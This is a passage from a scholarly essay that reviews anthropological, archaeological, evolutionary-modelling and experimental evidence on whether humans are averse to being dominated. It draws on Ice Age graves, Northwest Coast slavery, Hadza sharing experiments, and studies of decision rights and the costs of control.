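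The reason for the link matters as well. Crowded villages may need somebody to settle disputes, and groups with food worth stealing may need a war leader, so people could accept a leader because they gain from having one. Singh and Glowacki also describe a more coercive explanation, in which whoever controls the best fishing spot can demand goods or labour from everyone else, up to the point where they would do better to leave or fight. Those who meet the demands might resent them and stay anyway. A large village with a chief is consistent with all of these explanations.

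Rich places may also have held a larger share of people than their area suggests. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal patches of land. If people live as sparsely as the !Kung in 499 of them and as densely as the most crowded foragers of New Guinea in the other, about a quarter of the population lives in that one patch.

Proponents of the diverse histories model argue that a mixed past better explains why people everywhere seek dominance, which is puzzling if bands punished it for tens of thousands of years. But people would still have had reasons to dislike a master in a mixed past. A poor villager under a chief had more cause to mind domination than a forager who had never met a chief. Still, if many of our ancestors lived under chiefs, we can't infer a universal aversion to domination from the long time everyone supposedly lived without them.

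### Rich graves and seasonal police

Europe has the most striking signs of possible rank in the Ice Age. At Sungir in Russia, mourners buried a boy and a girl with large lances of straightened mammoth tusk. The graves at the site contained thousands of ivory beads, which must have taken some 10,000 hours to make. Some archaeologists reason that children can't have earned such treatment, so these two must have inherited their status.

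The archaeologist David Wengrow and the anthropologist David Graeber think this is the least likely explanation. In *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* (2015), they point out that a remarkable number of the people in these rich graves had unusual bodies. Some had congenital deformities, one was a dwarf and another was extremely tall. It would be odd for a ruling class to include so many such people. Burying a whole, clothed body was also unusual at the time, and mourners weighed some down with stones or mammoth bones, as if they feared the dead.

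Rich graves can even be a sign that people were trying to limit inequality. In *Many seasons ago*, Wengrow and Graeber (2018) report that native Californians normally burned a dead person's wealth or buried it with its owner. *The mismeasure of human history* explains that burying wealth with the dead stops descendants from inheriting it. An archaeologist who found only the graves might conclude that the society was very unequal.

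Wengrow and Graeber propose that Ice Age hunters deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality as the seasons changed. Their best examples come from much later peoples. On the Great Plains of North America, the Cheyenne and Lakota spent much of the year in small bands that needed no police. In late summer they gathered to hunt buffalo under a police force that could whip anyone who hunted without permission, destroy the offender's property, and kill people who resisted. The police lost their power when the bands dispersed after the season's rituals. Clans or warrior societies took turns supplying the police, so those who gave the orders one year had to obey them the next.

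These police had frightening powers, but only for a season, and they knew that their victims might soon be policing them. That is closer to checked power than to a master's power over a slave, and someone with a strong aversion to domination could reasonably agree to it. It is less clear that everybody under seasonal authority had agreed to it. Among the Inuit, according to an early study that Wengrow and Graeber use, fathers could coerce their sons in summer but not in the shared winter houses. The sons knew from winter that life could be different, but this doesn't mean they chose the summer rules.

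The evidence for the Ice Age is thinner. Archaeologists can work out from animal teeth and the positions of camps that people gathered at certain times of year, but the rules they lived by have left no such trace. Graeber and Wengrow nevertheless wrote in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that humans had spent most of the last 40,000 years or so moving between different forms of society. In *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), the historian Walter Scheidel calls this switching an attractive idea but says its extent is "surely impossible to know".

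Scheidel also draws the opposite lesson from the seasonal gatherings. He argues that because people joined in when they could have walked away, humans seem readier to live under hierarchical control than Graeber and Wengrow would like. This is a reasonable point about willingness to follow leaders, but it is less persuasive about domination, because being able to walk away is much of what protects a person from it.

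The anthropologist Chris Knight defends egalitarian origins. In his review *The Dawn of Everything, by David Graeber and David Wengrow*, Knight (2021) objects that the book starts too late and pays too little attention to Africa. The objection is good, since our species was well over 100,000 years old before anybody painted a cave in Europe. African sites are old enough to meet it, but they provide no better evidence of equality than of rank. In another review, *Wrong About (Almost) Everything*, Knight finds it hardly credible that free people would choose oppression just to make a change. The Plains hunters had a better reason than wanting a change, because one person who startled the herd could spoil the hunt for everybody.

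Wiessner, who has studied the !Kung (or Ju/'hoansi) for decades, partly disagrees with both sides. She insists, against Graeber and Wengrow, that the environment limits which arrangements people can choose. But she also doubts Boehm's picture of the weak constantly holding down the strong, which comes largely from scenes of meat sharing, when people are hungry and tense. Once they have eaten, they retell the story of the hunt repeatedly, and the hunter's reputation grows.

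A group of Ju/'hoansi told her that the core of their culture was respect for what others have to offer. They contrasted themselves with the Bantu, whom they called "big penises", their expression for domineering people. The remark suggests that they dislike dominance, even if respect does more than punishment to keep them equal. But equality can also be frustrating, and one capable Ju/'hoan complained of bumping against the sky.

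### New counts of inequality in prehistory

The Ice Age graves are on what Robb (2025), in *Achieving Equality*, calls a "greatest hits" list, the few spectacular sites that archaeologists keep citing as evidence of inequality in prehistoric Europe. To find out how typical they were, Robb reviewed the whole prehistory of Italy, Malta and neighbouring areas. For each period, he scored the traits that archaeologists usually treat as signs of inequality from 0 (no known cases) to 4 (present in every group). The only sign he found consistently was long-distance trade in exotic objects, which is also common in equal societies. Distinct elite houses appeared only well into the first millennium BC, and only in some regions.

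The scores are broad judgements and depend on which remains have survived. Still, they make it hard to treat a handful of rich graves as typical. Robb also argues that people kept their societies equal on purpose, but the evidence for this is weaker. Early farmers spread along the Mediterranean coast from the Adriatic to the Atlantic in about 500 years. Robb suggests that their villages kept splitting, which made tensions or hierarchy less likely to build up. But people who left because of a quarrel over land would have produced the same pattern of settlements.

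A worldwide project studied inequality by measuring houses in more than 1,000 settlements from the last 10,000 years. Live Science reported in April 2025 that inequality tended to grow with population, though not always. According to Washington State University's *New study reveals wealth inequality's deep roots in human prehistory*, irrigation and similar improvements widened the gap between rich and poor, while iron smelting often narrowed it.

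These measurements start too late to cover the Ice Age. They also measure wealth, so they can miss domination within a household. *The mismeasure of human history* notes that Iroquoian and Algonquian peoples and the peoples of the Pacific Northwest Coast all had impressive longhouses, but many of the people in the Northwest Coast houses were slaves. Comparing only the sizes of the houses might make these societies seem similarly unequal.

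### Nobles, commoners and slaves on the Northwest Coast

The Tlingit, Haida, Kwakiutl and other peoples of the coast from Alaska to Washington State fished, hunted and gathered. Hereditary nobles ranked above commoners, and slaves ranked below everyone. The nobles competed for titles at the potlatch, a feast where they praised themselves in speeches, broke or burned ancestral valuables, and sometimes killed slaves.

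They wanted slaves partly to process fish. A big seasonal catch goes bad unless people quickly clean, fillet, dry and smoke it, but rules of decorum often kept nobles, and even commoner men, from doing this work. They raided their neighbours for captives, mostly women, who joined the captors' households. The captives' children were also slaves. Nobles would not consider fetching firewood because it was so closely associated with slaves.

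Wengrow and Graeber report that slaves could make up as much as a quarter of a group's population, similar to estimates for classical Athens. The census figures behind this date from the early to mid nineteenth century, after European traders had arrived, but slavery on the Northwest Coast was probably much older. Some graves and fortifications suggest a form of bondage by about 1850 BC. Mourners arranged some of the dead in formal seated postures, while other graves contain mutilated bodies or people who seem to have been offerings. In the standard study, *Aboriginal Slavery on the Northwest Coast of North America* (1997, reissued in 2023), Donald argues that this was slavery by any reasonable cross-cultural definition and was central to these societies.

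The Northwest Coast therefore refutes the claim that resistance to domination always succeeds among foragers. A captive far from home, who might not speak her owners' language, couldn't join another camp as a Hadza can. She also couldn't count on the kind of coalition Boehm describes, because the free people around her benefited from her work.

How commoners felt about nobles is harder to know, because a commoner who admired a generous chief and one who feared him might both have attended the feast.

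### What the enslaved did about it

Wengrow and Graeber write that nobody has documented organised physical resistance to slavery, at least on any unusual scale, in the native territories of Oregon, Washington or northwestern California. Their claim covers only the southern end of the slaveholding region and the lands beyond it, not the Tlingit or the Haida. It also doesn't cover quieter resistance, which outsiders were less likely to notice. Few slaves left accounts of their own. The most detailed description of slavery among the Mowachaht of Vancouver Island comes from John Jewitt, a white captive they held from 1803 to 1805.

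In a legend of the Chetco of Oregon, their ancestors came by canoe from the north and enslaved the Wogies, a mild and skilful people whose work made their owners fat and lazy. One night after a feast, the Wogies packed up and left, and nobody saw them again.

Wengrow and Graeber interpret the story as a warning against keeping slaves. They also think it shows that the peoples of California, where slavery was rare, had knowingly rejected their northern neighbours' way of life. The archaeologist Robert Bettinger gives a more practical explanation. Californians stored acorns, which need so much grinding and leaching to make edible that raiders gained little by stealing them. Wengrow and Graeber reply that most Californians could also net and cure fish, so they would have been useful captives.

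Even on Wengrow and Graeber's interpretation, the legend mainly condemns slavery for what it does to the owners. The Yurok of northwestern California came closer to saying that they did not want to be slaves themselves. They told an ethnographer that if someone's purpose in life is to interfere with you, you must stop him, or you will become his slave or his "pet".

In the nineteenth century it became easier for slaves on the coast to escape, because travel was easier and naval ships and mission stations took in runaways. In 1886 a slave named Sah Quah asked the federal court in Sitka for papers that would free him. According to the Sealaska Heritage Institute, a Native cultural organisation in Alaska, he testified that Flathead Indians had captured him as a child and sold him into slavery. Traders had then passed him up the coast until he belonged to Nah-Ki-Klan, a Tlingit man in Sitka.

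Sah Quah swore in a petition, transcribed in Alaska Landmine's *Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2021), that Nah-Ki-Klan was illegally holding him "as a slave and chattel". In *In re Sah Quah* (1886), the District Court for Alaska ruled that keeping people in servitude "against their free will" violated the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States, and that a court would release anyone held this way.

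Sah Quah may have wanted his freedom for years before a court could grant it. We can't infer from his petition how many other slaves wanted theirs, and someone born into slavery on the coast might have felt differently from a man taken from his family as a child.

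## Evolutionary models of resistance to dominant individuals

Unlike Sah Quah, most dominated people have had no court that might free them, and those who fight back and lose are usually worse off than those who never tried. This makes an aversion to being dominated hard to explain in evolutionary terms, because if resisting a stronger individual tends to end in injury, natural selection should favour animals that give way.

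### When resisting pays

Suppose that living under a bully costs a person L, counted in food, safety and anything else that person cares about, including the plain dislike of being ruled. Someone who submits loses L for certain. Someone who resists succeeds with probability p and loses nothing. With probability 1 − p the resistance fails, and then the person still loses L and also pays a penalty c, such as a beating. The expected loss from resisting is therefore (1 − p)(L + c). Resisting is the better choice when this is smaller than L, which simplifies to:

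pL > (1 − p)c

In this example, L is 10 and c is 30. Someone alone might have a 0.1 chance of winning, so pL is 1 and (1 − p)c is 27, and it is better to submit. In a coalition with a 0.8 chance of winning, pL is 8 and (1 − p)c is 6, so the same person resists, although their aversion to domination is unchanged.

Ranking people by their behaviour can even put them in the wrong order. A person alone with L = 200 submits, since 20 is less than 27, while a coalition member with L = 8 resists, since 6.4 is more than 6. L also includes lost food, so people who mind going hungry but don't care who rules them may resist too.

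The rule assumes that a coalition already exists, but each member would rather let the others take the risk. Suppose the coalition has a 0.75 chance of winning without one particular member and 0.8 with that member. Staying out means a one-in-four chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 2.5, while joining means an expected loss of 8. If everybody reasons like this, no coalition forms, so a model of resistance has to explain why anyone joins.

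### Why a bystander would help

In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), Gavrilets, a biologist at the University of Tennessee, looked for a selfish reason to help a bully's victim. His model starts with a simulated group of animals that differ in strength. Whenever one finds food, another may try to take it, and each decides whether to fight. If fights are harmful, the animals evolve to fight only when they are strong enough relative to their opponent. Weaker animals give up the food they find without fighting, and the strong leave far more offspring.

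Gavrilets then adds a third animal that watches each conflict and may help the victim. The helper gets none of the food and risks injury, so its immediate payoff is never positive. But it competes with the bully to leave offspring. In the model, an animal's share of the group's offspring is its food raised to a power β, divided by the sum of that quantity across the group. Suppose β is 2 and three animals have one unit of food each, so each produces a third of the offspring. If one takes another's unit, they hold 2, 0 and 1, and the squares are 4, 0 and 1. The bully now produces 80% of the offspring, and the bystander's share drops from a third to 20%, although it lost no food. With β = 1, the bystander's share would have stayed at a third.

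Gavrilets told Science Illustrated's *Are we hardwired to cooperate or bully?* that "there is indeed a selfish reason for people to help the weak". Whether helping is worth the risk depends on how well allies fight together. In the model, the strength of a coalition of n animals is their average strength times n to the power α. With α = 1, two allies are as strong as the sum of their strengths. Helping evolved when α was about 3, which makes two allies eight times as strong as their average, more than one would expect of two unarmed fighters. Helping also evolved more readily in small groups with steep hierarchies, and where animals could judge each other's strength accurately. Once helping evolved, bullying fell dramatically but never disappeared.

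The model's great attraction is that it needs no kinship, reciprocity or concern for reputation. But it explains a wish to stop others from getting rich at someone else's expense, which is closer to a dislike of inequality than to an aversion to being dominated. An animal could have this wish and still bully others whenever it got the chance. The victim does benefit, because having a likely helper raises p.

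### Gossip and the sudden fall of the alpha

In *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, Calmettes and Weiss (2017) assume that individuals resent being dominated. They simulate a band of 15 males, each with a dominance score that combines his will and ability to dominate with his resentment at being dominated. The score peaks at age 25 and falls to zero at 50, when he dies. Males can form coalitions, and a coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor, which represents how well they can talk behind the alpha's back. A male may join only if he makes the coalition stronger and the coalition's score exceeds his own.

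Calmettes and Weiss raised the gossip factor gradually from zero. At low values, the highest-scoring male ranked first. At about 0.15, a coalition of all 15 males began to outrank him occasionally, and above about 0.35 it always did. At 0.15, the full coalition beats any male with less than about 15% of the band's total score. At 0.35, that threshold rises to about 35%, which no male in that simulation reached.

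The shift is sudden because the gossip factor barely declines until a coalition approaches 150 members, a rough estimate of how many people can keep track of each other. In a band of 15, almost every new member makes a coalition stronger, so a coalition of the whole band wins. When Calmettes and Weiss changed the model so that gossip failed in smaller groups, the band split into several coalitions instead.

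The model also doesn't explain why anyone resents being dominated. Calmettes and Weiss give each newborn a random score, and a male's score has no effect on how many offspring he leaves. They did this to show that equality could arise without any change in temperament. Resentment has no separate role in the equations, because it is part of the same number as aggressiveness. The results would be identical if that number were labeled "muscle" instead. Calmettes and Weiss describe the model as "a possible scenario" and not as a model of how equality evolved.

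Free riders are a problem too. Calmettes and Weiss gave each potential coalition a random score for how fully its members cooperate. The shift still happened, at a gossip factor of 0.18, but the winning coalition always scored above 0.95 out of 1. In effect, the band kept trying coalitions until it found one with hardly any free riders.

The equations also don't imply that members of the winning coalition are equals. Calmettes and Weiss argue that a member who acted like an alpha would provoke the rest. Against this kind of theory, Harvey (2014) argues in *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* that a coalition formed within a hierarchy will be hierarchical too. Harvey thinks handheld weapons came first. Once anybody could seriously hurt anybody else with a club or stone, individuals had to treat each other as equals, and only then could they form coalitions of equals. The Hadza's poisoned arrows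 have much the same effect.

Small groups may also become more peaceful without resentment, weapons or coalitions. Lin and Schank (2022), in *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, simulated animals that either always fight over food or never do. When the harm from a fight is twice the benefit of the food, standard theory predicts that half the population will be fighters. In groups that split on reaching 12 to 20 members, only 10% to 12% were fighters. The effect disappeared when most of the young moved to other groups. A small band may therefore be free of bullying because of its size, even if its members have never had to resist.

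### Killing the bully

Richard Wrangham, who studies human evolution at Harvard, thinks that conspiracy made the difference. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) starts with the earliest known fossils of our species, from Morocco about 315,000 years ago, which have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than those of earlier humans. Domestic animals differ from their wild relatives in similar ways, and researchers have produced such changes in foxes and mink by breeding only for tameness. Wrangham infers that natural selection was acting against reactive aggression, which is hot-tempered rather than planned.

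Wrangham compares nine explanations and finds that several don't explain who stopped violent men. Even if women preferred gentle mates and hunters preferred gentle partners, a violent man could still take what he wanted by force. With language, weaker men could find out who else wanted him dead, agree on a plan and ambush him at little risk. In the decision rule, planning raises p and makes failure less likely to get anyone killed. Over thousands of generations, violent men would have left fewer descendants.

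Chimpanzees also gang up on males in their own group, so they make a useful comparison. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) re-examined 13 severe attacks of this kind that Boehm had collected. Alpha males were among the attackers six times and were the victims only three times. In every case, the male who held the top rank afterwards had led the attack. Chimpanzees can depose an alpha, but another replaces him. In the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania, for example, four males attacked the alpha, Pimu, who was already wounded from a fight with a rival. Pimu died, and the male who led the attack took his place.

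Bonobos, which are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, are better at resisting bullies. Females regularly join forces against a male who has attacked one of them, and a male's rank depends largely on his mother's support. Alliances against bullies therefore don't require language, though a planned killing probably does. Bonobos still have alphas. Wrangham found no consistent evidence that women in hunter-gatherer societies form coalitions to control violent men.

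Wrangham acknowledges serious gaps in the case for conspiracy. Nobody knows how often people in the distant past killed bullies, and nobody has formally modeled when subordinates gain by killing an alpha, who may be useful to them in other ways. Language may have become sophisticated only after people had become calmer, in which case conspiracy can't have started that change.

The hypothesis also explains a decline in bullying better than it explains resistance. A coalition that can kill a bully can also kill harmless people, as the witchcraft killings among foragers show, so Wrangham expects selection to have made humans more conformist as well as less aggressive. Greater conformity would have made them more willing to submit to the group, whether or not they were willing to submit to a single dominant person.

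The conspirators could become tyrants themselves. Wrangham writes that the men who held bullies in check "became a power over the group". In the journal *Ethics & Politics*, Wrangham (2021) goes further, saying that these men held the power of life and death over everyone and used it to advance their own interests. Power (2019), in *The Goodness Paradox*, a review of Wrangham's book of that name, complains that this is equality among men, with women as "sexual pawns". For women, the killing of a violent alpha may have meant being dominated by several unchecked men instead of one.

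### Why people still dominate and defer

Even if our ancestors spent 300,000 years killing bullies, dominance persists in humans. Altschul (2024), in *Whither dominance?*, points out that dominance is usually the most prominent dimension of personality in great apes, while in humans psychologists treat it as one part of extraversion. The trait has become less prominent, but questionnaires measure assertiveness reliably in at least 24 cultures, and according to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, intimidation helps people gain rank in both Western and small-scale societies.

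Altschul also cites a study of 60 societies in which ethnographic texts described deference to superiors as a virtue 133 times and never as a fault. The study's definition of deference includes respect and loyalty as well as obedience, so some of these cases may be admiration. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply hate having anyone above them.

Deference may also have had evolutionary advantages. *The altruistic side of aggressive greed* (2014), a summary of a later model by Gavrilets and Fortunato, suggests that humans may have an innate preference for equality when groups seldom fight each other and for hierarchy when they often do. Some psychological evidence supports this kind of flexibility. *Rebels with a cause?* reports that people tend to dislike dominant individuals and seldom grant them influence willingly, but view them more favourably as leaders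 when groups compete or the economy is uncertain. A follower who needs a leader's protection has less to gain from getting rid of him, so L is smaller.

Influence among people can also become very unequal without coercion. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, built a model in which individuals choose whom to copy. The chance of choosing someone grows with that person's prestige, which depends on how often others have copied them. An exponent, the prestige sensitivity, sets how steeply that chance grows. Prestige has no effect when the exponent is 0, but when it is 1.5 or more and distance doesn't matter, the entire population copies a single individual.

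Morgan and colleagues measured the exponent in real people by putting 800 online volunteers into groups of ten and asking them to judge whether there were more blue or yellow dots. The volunteers completed ten trials alone, then 40 in which they could choose a group member to copy. They could see how often others had copied each member and how accurate that member had recently been. Their prestige sensitivity was 2.76. In the model, this means that doubling the value for a person's standing makes others nearly seven times as likely to choose that person. In a simulation of 5,000 generations, natural selection produced a similar sensitivity, because copying a well-regarded individual is an easy way to find a skilled one.

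The most popular volunteers had a lot of influence, but they couldn't punish anyone, and the others could drop them on the next trial. This is prestige, not domination, so a group whose members would all resist a bully can still look like an autocracy, with one person deciding almost everything.

### Could have evolved, or did

A model can show that a motive could have evolved by specifying conditions in which individuals who have it leave more descendants. Gavrilets has done this for helping a bully's victim. To show that the motive did evolve in humans, researchers would need to know whether our ancestors met those conditions, for instance how much stronger two allies were than one. Even if the conditions matched perfectly, people might instead have no special aversion to being dominated and simply have learned to compare possible gains and losses, which would often lead them to resist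 and submit at the same moments as people who had the aversion.

The models are even weaker on who would have the motive to resist. Calmettes and Weiss simulate males, although they suggest that each could stand for a couple, and the conspirators in Wrangham's account are men. Men may have evolved to resist a bully because he took their food and mates, but that leaves open whether women evolved to resist those men.

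## Experiments on being worse off, being controlled and choosing for oneself

In an experiment, a researcher can change one feature of a situation, keep the rest the same, and see whether people behave differently. If people pay to escape another person's control but wouldn't pay to escape the same outcome caused by luck, the control itself must bother them. Few experiments isolate control this cleanly. Most study something close to domination, such as having less than a neighbour, losing something to another player, or letting somebody else decide.

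### Giving and taking among the Hadza

The Hadza of Tanzania are among the peoples best known for refusing to be ruled, and anthropologists have often explained their food sharing by a preference for equality. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in an experiment with 117 Hadza adults, reported in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026).

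Researchers usually measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player has all the food and decides how much to give away. Players can't take food from the other person, even if they would like to, so they may look more generous than they are. *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Dolan, 2026) reports a version that allowed both giving and taking. Participants had either eight tokens to a campmate's four, or the reverse, and each token was worth one banana chip. In either case, moving two tokens would have made the shares equal. Participants decided in private and did not know which campmate it was.

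Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* reports that when participants had fewer tokens than a campmate, 59% took tokens from the campmate. Many of them took more than the two needed to make the shares equal. When participants had more, only 40.9% gave any away, 30% took even more, and the rest changed nothing. Across the two situations, the most common choice was to take everything.

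People who dislike inequality as such should be as ready to give when they have more as to take when they have less. Most participants instead tolerated inequality when it benefited them and objected when it benefited the other person, which suggests a self-regarding motive. The motive was not pure greed, since Smith and colleagues found few wholly self-interested participants, and men and younger people were more likely to share when they had more. About four in ten participants took nothing even when they had half as much as the campmate and could act in private, so the dislike of having less was common but far from universal.

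Smith and colleagues suggest that people share so much in camp because of demand sharing, or norms that the neighbours enforce, rather than a private wish for fairness. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) also attributes Hadza equality largely to social pressure. Earlier experiments, in which Hadza could put honey-filled straws into a common pot, support this explanation. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that as people moved between camps, their contributions followed the norms of the group they were in, not their own preferences.

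Hadza with more exposure to other cultures were also more tolerant of having less. Kristopher Smith, who led the research, told Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026) that, ironically, this leads to more inequality, because these people are not willing to take when they have less. Smith and colleagues suggest that markets may teach people to accept an unfavourable share, but people who spend time in villages may have been different to begin with. They may also have learned to regard taking another person's food as theft, and respecting property doesn't necessarily make someone more willing to take orders.

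Having less food is not the same as being dominated. The campmate with eight tokens had no power over the participant, who could leave the campmate with nothing and never have to answer for it. Participants were, in a very small way, in the position that Boehm's upstarts want, and many used that power to the full. This fits Boehm's view that people who resist domination would often like to dominate, but we can't learn from it how the campmates would have felt if they had known.

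### Having less, losing something and falling in rank

Children in many places also object to having less. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015), pairs of children received an unequal offer of food, and one child could accept it or reject it, leaving both with nothing. In all seven societies, children often rejected offers that gave them one piece and their partner four. Older children also often rejected offers that gave them more, but only in three of the societies. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, points out that the other child had done nothing, so a rejection may have been a protest at the adult who made the offer.

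Marczyk ran an experiment to separate the effect of having less than someone else from the effect of being wronged. The 309 participants, all in the United States, started with 100 points, worth 25 cents. Each was told that another player had taken 20 of their points, destroyed 20 of them without gaining anything, or gained 20 points without anyone losing any. (The other player did not exist, and everyone got the full 25 cents.) The participant could then deduct 30 points from the player at no cost. Marczyk varied the player's starting points so that the player finished behind the participant, level with them or ahead. The table gives the share of participants who made the deduction.

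| What the other player did | Finished behind | Finished level | Finished ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took 20 of the participant's points | 39% | 47% | 75% |
| Destroyed 20 of the participant's points | 53% | 51% | 63% |
| Gained 20 points at nobody's expense | 19% | 14% | 18% |

Participants rarely punished a player who had got ahead without harming them. About half punished a player who had taken points from them, even when that player ended up no better off than they did. Inequality mattered mainly when a player had created it by taking points. Each percentage comes from only about 35 people, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the last row and the other two is large.

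This is closer to domination, because taking or destroying someone's points interferes with what they have. But the participants were punishing a single act that was already over, and nobody had power over what happened to them next. A person could strongly resent a thief and still be content to live under a ruler who never stole.

People might also mind losing rank. In *Self-interest overrides rank-reversal aversion in resource distribution* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024), 55 online participants each received a fixed number of points that always put them second of three players. They could accept or reject a transfer of points between the other two. The transfer never changed their own points, but it could move them to first, move them to last or leave them second. Participants rejected 35% of the transfers that would have put them last and 17% of those that would have kept or raised their rank.

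These participants lost nothing else by falling in rank, and nobody gained power over them. Those who rejected transfers that lowered their rank had something like Kolodny's complaint about rank, but many participants did not share it. One group of 15 rejected about three quarters of these transfers, while another group of 12 accepted nearly every transfer. People may vary as much in how they feel about domination, but that would have to be tested separately.

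Being responsible for an outcome also changes how people feel about it. In *Advantageous Inequity Aversion Does Not Always Exist*, participants in China seemed to dislike having more than someone else when they had set the split themselves, but to prefer having more when they hadn't. This makes it hard to learn what people think of an arrangement by asking them to design one.

### Paying to keep a decision

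Some experiments directly measure whether people want to decide for themselves. This is hard to measure because people often have practical reasons to keep control of a decision. A homeowner who refuses to let a builder choose the tiles may just expect the builder to choose badly.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) avoided this problem in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In the first part of their experiment, each principal could keep a decision about a project or hand it to another participant, the agent, whose interests were partly different. Whoever held the decision chose between two versions of the project and decided how much effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely but cost more. Each principal stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent to hand the decision over.

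At that level of effort, a principal should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. Each option amounts to a gamble with a known chance of success and known payments. In the second part, the same people saw these gambles again, with no decision attached, and stated how much certain money each was worth to them. If principals had cared only about the payments, they would have valued the two gambles equally. Instead, they valued the gamble that came from giving up the decision about 17% more on average, so the typical principal required a more valuable gamble in return for giving up the decision. A large majority of participants put some value on the decision itself.

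This is good evidence that people will pay to decide, but they may have several reasons. They may not want anyone else to decide for them, which is close to an aversion to being dominated. They may like deciding for someone else, since the principal's choice also affected the agent's earnings. Or they may want to rely on themselves, in which case they would not be happy to leave the choice to dice, as someone who wanted only to be free of other people's decisions would be.

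Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tested these three motives (self-reliance, a desire for independence from others and a desire for power) in France and Japan. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, which replicated the original Swiss result. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country.

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Freedom, Power and Interference*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their experiment, people valued decision rights mainly because they did not want others to interfere with their outcomes, and less because they enjoyed making the decision. The two experiments divided the possible motives differently, so each may have measured something the other missed. Until somebody explains the disagreement, people's willingness to pay for the right to decide is only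 weak evidence that they are averse to being dominated.

A simpler experiment gives some evidence for self-reliance as a motive. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer. To maximize their expected earnings, given their own estimates of who was likely to be right, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. People will therefore pay for control even when there is nobody to resist, since the partner here only answered a question and had no power over them.

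Teams that reach decisions smoothly put little or no extra value on keeping control of their decisions, far less than individuals do, but teams that quarrel over what to do value it very highly. This looks more like an unwillingness to let an outsider settle the argument than a defence of personal independence, since members of a quarrelling team have already lost much of their freedom to decide alone.

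### Forcing a minimum

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied how people respond when someone chooses to restrict them. An agent starts with 120 points and can give some up to a principal, who receives two points for each one. Before the agent decides how many to give up, the principal can set a small minimum. A purely selfish agent would give up as little as possible, so setting a minimum ought to benefit the principal.

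Forcing the minimum often backfired. The table shows the average number of points that agents gave up in three versions of the game. Each agent said how many points they would give up if the principal forced the minimum and how many if the principal left them free to choose.

| Minimum the principal could force | Agents left free | Agents with the minimum forced |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
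| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal forced a minimum. With the highest minimum, the average amount given hardly changed, because the rule forced people who would otherwise have given little to give a good deal. When the minimum was 5 points, about three quarters of the principals left their agents free and earned more by doing so. Many of the agents who reacted badly said that the principal's decision showed distrust and limited their freedom to choose.

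The agents were upset that somebody had chosen to restrict them. When Falk and Kosfeld made a minimum of 10 part of the rules, so that no principal had chosen it, agents gave more than when a principal imposed the same minimum. An aversion to being dominated would explain this result, but so would hurt at not being trusted. Complete trust between the principal and the agents could prevent that hurt even if nothing limited the principal's power.

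The details of the game favour hurt as the explanation. The principal could impose a minimum in every round, so by Pettit's definition the agent's choice depended on the principal's goodwill whether or not the principal imposed one. Yet agents gave generously when the principal set no minimum. They behaved as though they minded the use of the power much more than its existence, unlike the American colonists who kept protesting after Parliament repealed the tax.

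Later researchers have found smaller effects. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in total. They largely confirmed that some people hold back when a principal controls them, but the principal usually gained more by forcing a minimum than they lost when people held back. Hagemann (2007), in *What's in a Frame?*, reported that the effect depended on the wording of the instructions. A principal who "forces" a minimum may provoke people more than one who "sets" it.

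The reaction also depends on whether the control seems fair. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011) found in *Legitimacy of Control* that agents reacted less negatively to a minimum when it wasn't aimed at one particular agent. When a binding minimum applies to both parties, the negative reaction can disappear. This is some of the better experimental evidence that people dislike domination rather than rules in general, because a rule that binds everyone gives no one unchecked power over anyone else. But it also fits a dislike of being singled out, which is very hard to separate from a dislike of domination in a two-player game.

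Agents gained by resisting in all these games, because an agent who gave up 12 points instead of 25 kept 13 more. In the decision-rights experiments, by contrast, people gave up money to stay in control. A much harder test of whether agents mind the control itself would be an experiment in which they had to pay to get rid of a controlling principal and could then end up no better off than before.

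### Threatened freedoms and trusted choosers

Psychologists call some of this behaviour reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened. Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966. It explains why a teenager may want to see a film more after a parent forbids it. Since most early work on reactance used Western students, critics suspected that the idea described people in individualistic countries better than people elsewhere.

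Jonas, Graupmann and colleagues (2009), in *Culture, self, and the emergence of reactance*, found that people from individualistic backgrounds reacted more strongly to a threat to their personal freedom, while people from collectivistic backgrounds reacted more strongly to a threat to a freedom they shared with their group. Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas (2015), in *Observing the restriction of another person*, studied how people respond when somebody else loses a freedom. Among 159 people, those who defined themselves mainly by their relationships reacted strongly when a member of their own group was restricted, but not when an outsider was. Those who thought of themselves as independent reacted most when they were restricted themselves. A second study, of 180 people from different cultural backgrounds, found a similar pattern.

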